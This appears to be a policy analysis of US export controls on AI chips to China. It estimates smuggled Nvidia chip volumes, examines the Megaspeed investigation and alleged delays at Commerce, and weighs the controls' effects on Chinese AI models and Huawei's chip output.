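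The largest new allegation by far comes from The Information. According to Grunewald, it reported that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange at least $7.5 billion worth of shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report cites two people who know the executive. If the report is accurate, this network moved more chips than all the cases on Epoch's April list combined, though the two counts may overlap.

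Epoch AI's total already includes a large allowance for undiscovered smuggling, so adding the 240,000 newly alleged chips to it would be a mistake. Epoch's median for the two years is 466,000 chips, of which the April list contains 157,000. If the new allegation is true, it would account for most of the remaining 309,000. That would support Epoch's view that most smuggling was still hidden in April, but much less of it would be hidden now. Dividing the longer list by the old 25% would therefore count many of the same chips twice.

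Some reports also suggest that Chinese organizations are using restricted chips. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports the discovery of some of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models. These traces are weaker evidence of smuggling than chips found in a Chinese network, since a developer could have rented the chips abroad.

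The 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China were only about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so Nvidia's description of smuggling as "a drop in the bucket" is roughly true relative to its worldwide sales. But they make up a much larger share of China's supply.

### What the estimates leave out

The smuggling figures cover only chips physically inside China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies also had remote access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than twice its figure for smuggling, and it calls this the most uncertain of all its estimates. Its full tally is:

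| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

On these figures, smuggled chips make up 25% of the computing power inside China, but only 16% of the total when rented chips are included. Smuggled and rented chips together make up about 52% of that total. Grunewald, writing in November 2026, puts their combined share at "almost half". A companion article in ChinaTalk estimated China's total from the work its AI companies do and also arrived at 2.8 million. This makes the total somewhat more credible but doesn't show how much of it was smuggled.

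The tally also counts all of Huawei's chips as Chinese-made, although TSMC made many of their dies before the foundry rule of January 2025. Those dies are arguably also a large leak in the controls.

Counting in H100-equivalents overstates the importance of smuggled chips for running models, because it ignores memory speed, the main strength of the H20s that China bought legally. CNAS calculated that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the computing power China acquired for training models in 2024, but only 6% of what it acquired for running them.

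The estimates also do not show how many of the chips work. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service smuggled chips in a large cluster, and that outsiders do not know how well other engineers can repair them. ChinaTalk does not subtract worn-out chips from its estimate. Some chips may also have left China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong.

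None of the three estimates goes beyond the end of 2025, and the CNAS figure covers only 2024. Epoch AI found that smuggling grew between 2024 and 2025, partly because the H20 ban gave buyers a stronger reason to buy smuggled chips. The arrests of 2026 have probably made smuggling riskier, and licensed H200s gave some large companies an alternative. But Beijing has kept most of those H200s out of the mainland, so the demand for smuggled chips may not have fallen much.

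## Who investigates violations, and what did the Megaspeed case show?

BIS writes the export rules and investigates violations, but it cannot prosecute anyone, and it needs Singapore's consent to enter a warehouse there. It therefore shares most serious cases with the Justice Department and foreign police. All three were involved in the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026.

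### Agents, prosecutors and foreign police

| Body | What it does | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| BIS special agents | Investigate breaches of the EAR and make arrests | Need prosecutors to bring criminal charges |
| BIS export control officers | Check buyers and equipment abroad | Need the host government's consent |
| Justice Department | Directs criminal investigations and prosecutes | Must prove that the accused broke the law willfully |
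| FBI | Investigates smuggling, especially where it suspects spying | Relies on BIS to confirm that an item needed a license |
| Foreign police and customs | Enforce their own country's laws | Usually cannot enforce American export rules |

BIS can fine a company or bar it from receiving American goods without going to a criminal court, and it doesn't have to show that the company meant to break the rules. If it expects a violation soon, it can issue a temporary denial order, which bars the company from receiving those goods for up to 180 days. A criminal conviction requires much stronger evidence but can bring up to 20 years in prison.

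BIS conducts end-use checks either before it grants a license or after the goods arrive. An officer visits the buyer's address, compares serial numbers with the exporter's records and asks who uses the equipment. BIS had roughly 150 special agents in 2024 and about a dozen officers posted abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. It completes roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year, on goods of every kind.

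By one account, BIS had $122 million for enforcement in 2025. Megaspeed alone has bought Nvidia hardware worth nearly 40 times that amount since 2023, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). Kessler wants to hire at least 300 enforcement officers in 2027, which could roughly triple the number of agents if most of the hires were agents.

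Because BIS has so few people, it depends heavily on exporters to screen customers and hand over records. This works well when the exporter has no stake in the case, but an exporter has a financial interest in keeping its largest customers.

### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed, which rents out computing power, grew out of the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese games company. Bot Mutiny notes that BIS recorded "7Road International" as an alias for Megaspeed. EconoTimes reports that Megaspeed has acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, in hardware worth $4.6–4.8 billion. Its orders may have been much larger, as International Business Times' *Commerce Investigators Sent Nvidia Cases to FBI After Being Thwarted Within Department* (2026) cites a Reuters report of contracts worth more than $13 billion.

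Those purchases were not necessarily illegal. At the time, Megaspeed needed a license only if it was sending the chips to China or if its ultimate parent was Chinese, in which case it needed one even to buy them. Investigators therefore had to find out where the chips were and who really owned the company.

### The inquiry and the check in Singapore

The official American account is a joint statement that the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued on 16 November. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. (She is not related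 to Nvidia's Jensen Huang.)

Singapore's police and customs had already opened their own inquiry in February 2025, without a request from any other country, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), also an official account. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police were investigating whether someone had broken Singaporean law by making false declarations when buying servers. A buyer who lies to a supplier about who will use a server may commit fraud in Singapore even if Singaporean law allows the server to be shipped to China.

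At least one supplier had also become suspicious by then. On 8 December 2026 American prosecutors unsealed a new indictment of three people over servers containing Nvidia chips. *Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers. The loss is unbooked* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that, according to the prosecutors, the maker of the servers had put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. No court has tested this allegation, and Megaspeed is not charged in the indictment.

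Nvidia's chief executive gave a somewhat different reason for the "no sell" decision when he testified under oath in December 2026. According to the Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said Nvidia had been inspecting its chips at Megaspeed until it "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and its general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped the sales. Both reasons may be true, but the official dates show that Nvidia acted only after the government had asked for its records.

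Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with American inspections and has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Huang was describing Nvidia's inspections, not the government's, so the two accounts don't directly contradict each other.

### How many chips were missing?

Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling includes 50,000 chips that Megaspeed imported but Nvidia could not find in its data centers. If Megaspeed had 136,000 in all, Nvidia had cataloged about 86,000:

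136,000 − 50,000 = 86,000

About 37% were therefore unaccounted for. These counts come from press reports and researchers, and the American joint statement does not include any.

Huang's testimony suggests an innocent explanation. He said that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data center sets them up, so an inspector who counts only running machines would miss them. Nvidia's later statement that it had found nearly all of the chips is consistent with this explanation. But the replica servers in the Supermicro case showed that counting boxes proves little unless someone opens them, and Huang said Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look at all of them.

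### The email from Nvidia's lawyer

The most disputed part of the story begins in August 2025, and it rests mostly on unnamed officials who spoke to The New York Times. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, summarizes their account:

1. Teter emailed the BIS agents on the case and wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about it.
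2. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler.
3. Kessler told them to keep handling the case strictly by the book.
4. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work, and the case moved to Justice.

A company's lawyers often contact investigators, and Nvidia had records to provide as a supplier. But it was unusual for Teter to invoke the agents' own boss. Some officials thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case, presumably because a defense lawyer could later argue that politics had influenced the investigation.

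The joint statement confirms that Justice took the lead after the June check, but does not mention the email or a pause. The transfer was fairly normal, because BIS cannot prosecute, and prosecutors often ask an agency to suspend a parallel inquiry so that suspects can't use it to learn what evidence the government has. The case might have moved to Justice without the email, though the order of events in the Times account makes it look as if the email caused the transfer.

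Kessler's reported reply also supports him, although the source is a Commerce official. If he did give Nvidia permission, he may have meant only that its lawyer could offer help. The public evidence that he gave permission is what Teter reportedly wrote, and Teter had an interest in sounding authorized.

*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Teter also told a White House official that Alice Huang was "not as important" in Megaspeed as she made out. BIS had interviewed Huang as Megaspeed's chief executive.

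### Singapore's complaint

Singapore asked the United States for help with its own Megaspeed inquiry in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance", according to Singaporean officials' statements as reported in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Singapore's home affairs ministry made the complaint public on 12 November 2026. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* that a Singaporean minister was in Washington that day and the next, and that both governments agreed to keep discussing the case.

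The complaint is official and comes from a government that had helped with the June check only three months before its request. It is not clear why that government got so little in return. The request reached Washington within weeks of Teter's email, at about the time the case was changing hands, and prosecutors are often reluctant to share evidence before they bring charges. Poor coordination could explain the limited response as well as interference could.

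The American response still did some damage to relations with Singapore. Singapore's police can question people and seize records that BIS agents cannot reach, but they have less reason to do so if Washington does not help them build a case under Singaporean law. The two governments have since tried to repair relations. On 24 November Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore would continue its investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

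### Seventeen months without a listing

BIS filed the rule adding Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the end-use check. The rule appeared in the Federal Register two days later. BIS presumes it will refuse any license to supply them. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that these were the first additions to the list since October 2025.

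Nvidia's "no sell" list was a poor substitute in the meantime, because it is only the company's own policy, while an Entity List entry binds every seller of items subject to the EAR. Stanciuc writes that Bloomberg found Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the date Nvidia says it cut the company off. At Megaspeed's average price of about $35,000 a chip, that would be roughly 22,000 chips, or fewer if they were newer, more expensive models. Some may have been on order before June 2025, and importing them was not in itself a violation. But an earlier listing would have made most of these shipments unlawful without a license.

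In a television interview on 13 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent criticized Commerce for this delay. He said the Treasury, Defense and State departments and the US Trade Representative were among those who had favored a listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

The rules of the committee that votes on listings show what the pen is worth. Commerce chairs it, according to the Federal Register notice, the Treasury sits on it only "where appropriate", and the Trade Representative has no seat. Since a listing takes a majority, the outcome could depend on whether the Treasury took part:

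- **With the Treasury taking part:** Defense, State and the Treasury have three votes of five, enough to list Megaspeed over Commerce's objection.
- **Without the Treasury:** Defense and State have two votes of four, one short.

Any member can propose a company, and the committee has 30 days to vote, counted only from when the chair circulates the proposal. Bessent did not say whether the committee ever voted on Megaspeed. If it did and the Treasury took part, Commerce probably held back publication, as it reportedly did with more than 100 other companies.

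President Trump came close to confirming a delay while defending Lutnick on 16 November. Public Trust Tracker quotes him as saying "He might have delayed it," apparently about the listing. This was a remark to reporters, not a finding, but Trump had little reason to invent it.

### Did other cases stall?

CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), published on 3 December 2026, made the accusation against Commerce much broader. Four unnamed sources told CBS that investigators were so frustrated with interference that they began taking cases to the FBI. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes the central claim, that dozens of inquiries into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. International Business Times reports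 that a spokesman for Lutnick called the allegations "completely false".

The four people worked in or around the same department and may share a grievance as well as knowledge, since many experienced staff left BIS on bad terms. Their account fits Bessent's complaint and the long pause in listings, but neither is evidence about criminal investigations. The claim should become easier to test with time. If agents took dozens of promising cases to the FBI in 2025, some should lead to charges, and court papers usually show which agency began an investigation and when.

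Moving a case to the FBI also solves only part of the problem. To prosecute, the government normally needs BIS to certify that the item required a license and that nobody had obtained one. The FBI cannot impose BIS's fines or put a company on the Entity List, and many violations do not meet the criminal standard of willfulness. A small distributor that ignored obvious warning signs might lose its export privileges in a BIS case but go unpunished if the case were left to prosecutors.

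### Nvidia's chief executive under oath

Congress had begun asking questions before most of these reports appeared. On 4 November the chairmen of three House committees invited Jensen Huang to a closed briefing. House lawmakers questioned him for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and he testified before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, ordered Nvidia to preserve all its records on the matter, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

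Huang told the senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had seen no proof that Megaspeed was among them, but Nvidia was still investigating. He said the chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer" and that the company had never knowingly broken export law. His acknowledgment of smuggling departs from Nvidia's public statement in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, and it narrows the legal question to what Nvidia knew.

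Huang also acknowledged a past relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. He said he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about it, had never given her sensitive information and did not believe she was a spy. The relationship matters to enforcement because BIS was relying on Nvidia for records and inspections of Megaspeed, the company she ran. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) transcribes the exchange, in which Senator Ruben Gallego said that spies influence their targets as well as collect information. Nobody has shown that she influenced Nvidia's handling of Megaspeed, and Nvidia eventually stopped selling to it.

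Teter may be a more important witness than Huang because he stopped the sales and wrote to the investigators. The Korea Times reports that Teter testified the day before the Senate hearing and contradicted Huang.

The White House's role in Huang's return to his job is a separate concern. Nvidia's board removed him in November and soon reinstated him. Huang testified that Trump called him twice in between, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have administration officials give the board assurances about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang also acknowledged giving $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom. There is no evidence that the White House's involvement or the donation affected the Megaspeed case, but the prosecutors who must decide whether anyone at Nvidia broke the law now know that the president and vice president wanted its chief executive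 back.

### Seventeen defendants and an eighteen-fold increase

In the joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice defend their enforcement by citing 17 defendants charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. They also claim an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration.

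The Supermicro case is among the largest export cases the government has ever brought. An administration that put Nvidia's sales above everything else probably would not have charged a co-founder of one of Nvidia's main server builders. But the number of cases does not refute the CBS report, because prosecutions could rise while Commerce's own inquiries slowed if agents took stalled cases to the FBI. Some of the six investigations may also have begun before 2025, as the Megaspeed inquiry did.

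The penalty figure is harder to accept. In April 2023, under Biden, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei. Eighteen times that one fine would be:

18 × $300 million = $5.4 billion

That is more than 20 times the Applied Materials penalty of February 2026, so the departments are very unlikely to be comparing total penalties under the two presidents. They may mean the typical penalty per case, but they do not say in the statement how they calculated the increase.

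### How much depended on individuals?

The timing of the listing is the best evidence that a few officials had a lot of influence. BIS needed only to find a significant risk of diversion, and it had much of the relevant information by the summer of 2025. But it filed the rule only after the political pressure grew, two weeks after the Times report and ten days after Bessent's interview. The pressure seems to have changed more than the evidence in the meantime.

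The general pause in listings during the trade truce with China is a more plausible reason for BIS not listing Megaspeed than a request from prosecutors to wait. Such a request would make sense in a secret investigation, but Megaspeed had known about this one since agents questioned its chief executive. If the pause was the reason, Megaspeed got no special favor, but a handful of senior officials would still have decided that a company under criminal investigation could keep buying American chips.

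The investigation depended less on them. Agents refused a meeting that their boss had reportedly allowed, Singapore ran its own inquiry, and the Justice Department could continue the work after Commerce stopped. These overlapping powers make it difficult for one official to end a criminal case quietly. They protect much less against delays in listings, fines and temporary denial orders, which all go through BIS.

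Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted chips, that Teter's email caused Commerce to halt its work, or that Lutnick ordered anyone to drop a case. Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December 2026 to the Senate committee, which has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear. The documents may resolve more of these questions than his testimony, especially the emails among Teter, Kessler and the agents, the Justice Department's request for a pause, and the record of any committee vote on Megaspeed.

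## Have the controls slowed China's AI?

The controls have very probably left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have. Their effect on Chinese AI models is harder to measure, because those models trail the best American ones by months and the gap has several possible causes. The effects on Chinese chipmakers are mixed, because the controls give them customers but deny them the machines and memory they need to serve those customers well.

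Any estimate of how much the controls have slowed China's AI depends on a guess about what would have happened without them. Delayed effects make the estimate harder. Chinese companies stockpiled chips and parts before the rules took hold, and factories take years to build, so the 2022 controls may only now be reaching full effect.

### Computing power in the two countries

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slow.

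Other estimates of China's share differ mostly because they count different things. ChinaTalk's tally can be set against a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents:

| Chips counted | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.36 million | 7% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

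Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure, just over 5%, because it counts only chips made by Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and leaves out smuggled and rented ones.

The United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. That is about eight times as much as China had on its own soil, and five times as much as Chinese companies could use once rented chips are included. ChinaTalk puts the Chinese total, including rented chips, at 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the second ratio could be anywhere from three to eight. The Chinese total may be nearer the high end if *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) is right that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, that would be around a million chips.

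Chinese factories are not about to close the gap. Epoch AI compares the output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia's:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 (estimate) | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much total computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, that figure reaches only 6%. These estimates use the chips' rated performance, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider.

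### How much of the gap is due to the controls?

Chinese AI firms have fewer chips than their American rivals partly because they have less money. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, so they would probably have bought far fewer chips even without the controls. But a company short of chips also has less to sell, so the controls may be part of the reason their revenue is low.

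Nvidia's H20 sales in China allow a rough estimate. Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million of the chips, which ChinaTalk counts as 224,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose they could have spent the same money on chips of the H100's speed, and that an H20 cost $12,000 and the faster chip $30,000:

1,500,000 × 12,000 ÷ 30,000 = 600,000

Chinese companies would have gained about 376,000 H100-equivalents, or 13% of China's estimated total. If they had bought as many of the faster chips as they did H20s, the gain would have been about 1.3 million, or 45%. Both figures may be too high, because they ignore the H20's fast memory and because companies with free access to the best chips would have smuggled and rented fewer. But the estimate also covers only one product, and Chinese companies have been unable to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips legally, which could make the figures too low.

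The early controls also had large gaps. Huawei had stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and TSMC-made dies, and the Institute for Progress points out that DeepSeek trained its best models on American chips it had bought legally. China's successes up to 2025 are therefore weak evidence of how its developers would do under effective controls.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a lag that ranged from four to 14 months. It used an index that combines many benchmarks.

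Scores from one point in time make the gap look smaller. The anonymous website *US vs China* quotes Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which puts the best American model only 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one. In early 2023 the gap was between 17.5 and 31.6 points. The newer figure appears to come from Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. Most people's questions don't need the strongest model, so the gap could be larger on difficult programming or research. Both measures cover only models that outsiders can test, so they miss any lead that companies keep in-house.

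Chinese developers have said fairly openly that they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading proprietary ones because it was trained with less computation ("fewer total training FLOPs"). The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's, which delayed the release.

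eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports a similar mood across the industry. At a conference in Beijing that January, Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research.

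These statements are good evidence that the chip shortage matters, although a developer may blame a shortage for its own mistakes. Beijing promotes Chinese chips as adequate, so Chinese companies have little political reason to complain about them, and DeepSeek's explanation is specific enough to be credible. The statements do not show how many months the shortage has delayed Chinese developers.

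### Why isn't the gap in models wider?

Better algorithms let developers get the same result from fewer chips. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A developer with one-sixth of the leader's computing power could then match today's best model in a year, provided it learned of the improvements as they appeared. For a ratio of *r*, the delay in years is:

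ln *r* ÷ ln 6

In this simple model, the American advantage of five to eight times would put China 11 to 14 months behind. The measured gap averages seven months, which corresponds to an advantage of only 2.8 times, so by this measure Chinese developers are doing better than the model predicts. They may concentrate their chips on fewer projects, or the benchmarks may miss some of the gap.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also gives algorithms most of the credit for recent progress. He is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and writes that most of those released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. China has enough chips for that. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations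 per second. If the site achieved 30% of its rated speed:

81,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (2.4 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 4.2 million seconds, or 48 days

DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei chips suggests that such a run would be difficult in practice, but the controls have not made it impossible for China to train a model of that size. The shortage probably does more harm before and after the final training run, when developers need chips to test new ideas and then to serve customers. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Horinger has only about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so a company using Colossus 2 can test many more ideas at once.

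Chinese developers can also train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a practice called distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials had reportedly answered the charge in talks that July by calling distillation a standard technique. American companies do use it too, and it is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

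How much distillation helps Chinese developers is disputed. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one unnamed US official said Washington saw it as the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, chip controls alone cannot preserve the American lead in models. However, a developer that relies on copying will tend to stay somewhat behind, because it needs a better model to copy.

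### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Demand for Chinese AI chips has grown. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 in 2024, when Nvidia legally delivered about a million to China, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in September 2026 that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, although Huawei concedes that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that his Chinese competitors have become "giants".

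China started building this industry before the AI chip controls. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for training in 2019. Beijing also helps Huawei by limiting imports, including imports of the licensed H200s. The American controls made Chinese companies more willing to buy second-best chips, but Huawei would have sold some anyway.

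Huawei's growth also still depends heavily on foreign parts. Epoch AI breaks down the 1.5 million chips by the memory they use:

| Chip and memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, slower Chinese memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C, stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

A 910C is worth about 0.77 of an H100 and a 950 about half of one. The chips that use foreign HBM therefore supply:

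430,000 × 0.77 + 80,000 × 0.5 ≈ 370,000 H100-equivalents

That is 42% of Huawei's output for the year. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as Chinese companies supplied in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's newest chip is also slower than its last one by this measure. The Council on Foreign Relations noticed this in the company's own plans and took it as a sign of manufacturing trouble. Epoch AI thinks Huawei likely shrank each of the chip's two processor dies from about 665 to 400 square millimeters because the Chinese foundry SMIC struggles to make large dies without defects. Many dies for the older chip reportedly came from TSMC. Huawei would have had little reason to shrink the dies if it had been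 free to choose its foundry.

Huawei is finding ways to work around its chips' limits. It uses the 950PR to process users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed, and saves its scarce HBM for writing the answers. It also links hundreds of chips into one system to make up for the weakness of each chip. If the 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300. That could make it competitive for running models, even though it offers less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar.

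In September 2026, Huawei presented a faster roadmap for its future chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) takes this roadmap into account and still projects that Huawei will remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

### What economists have measured

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with similar companies that the controls had not affected. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% more than expected from market movements, a total loss of $130 billion in market value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also declined.

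The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not under controls, and the researchers found no evidence that the suppliers replaced the lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries. So American companies lost more than the banned sales. However, the study covers many kinds of supplier and mostly reflects the years before the AI boom, so its averages are a poor guide to a company like Nvidia, which has had more orders than it could fill.

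*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) uses patents from the first two decades of this century to measure how far inventors in each country built on domestic patents instead of the other country's. In fields with more decoupling, China produced more patents, but its companies were less productive and investors valued them less. This fits Huawei's experience, where losing foreign technology led to more effort and worse products. But the finding is a correlation across all technologies, and the data predate the 2022 controls. Chinese subsidies also encouraged companies to file patents of little value.

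### Does the lead buy time?

The most ambitious argument for the controls is that a lead over China would let American developers slow down and make their systems safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that on safety. With no lead, any company that paused would fear being overtaken. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

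The evidence supports only part of this. The United States has a large lead in computing power, but its models are about seven months ahead, so pausing development for six months would leave it a lead of about one month. Stricter controls might widen the lead in models, though algorithmic progress and distillation tend to narrow it.

A lead also improves safety only if companies use it to slow down, which the controls don't require. American developers compete with each other as well as with China, and any of them would fear losing customers by pausing alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits on their models' ability to predict text, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that text prediction doesn't measure what models learn in the later stage of training.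 Amodei thinks some forms of coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions whether a lead in models would bring security. He asks how a small advantage would turn into military dominance when factories, energy and alliances matter too, and how China would react if it saw the United States gaining an overwhelming lead. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would control an AI powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant.

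The fundamental question, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, is whether AI that could build its own successors without human help would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or have gradual effects. If the lead were decisive, being even a few months ahead could matter enormously, and the case for strict controls now would be much stronger. If the effects were gradual, China would have time to catch up. Both sides of the debate over controls have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

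### What the controls cost

Critics of the controls point first to lost revenue. Huang valued Nvidia's opportunity in China at about $50 billion in 2025 and expected it to grow by 50% a year, which would make it $75 billion in 2026. That would be about 16% of Nvidia's annual revenue, which is about $463 billion at the latest quarter's rate of $115.8 billion. The actual loss is smaller as long as memory and packaging are scarce, because Nvidia can sell most of the same chips to other customers. The loss would be much more serious if demand elsewhere fell, so the Chinese market matters most to American suppliers as insurance against a slump.

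The controls could also backfire by creating a stronger Chinese industry. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 offer a way to test this. They give the computing power installed in the United States as a multiple of what Chinese companies can use:

| US policy | Weak growth in Chinese chipmaking | Strong growth in Chinese chipmaking |
|---|---|---|
| China may rent chips through American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
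| Strict controls on renting and smuggling, and no H200 sales | 17 | 5 |

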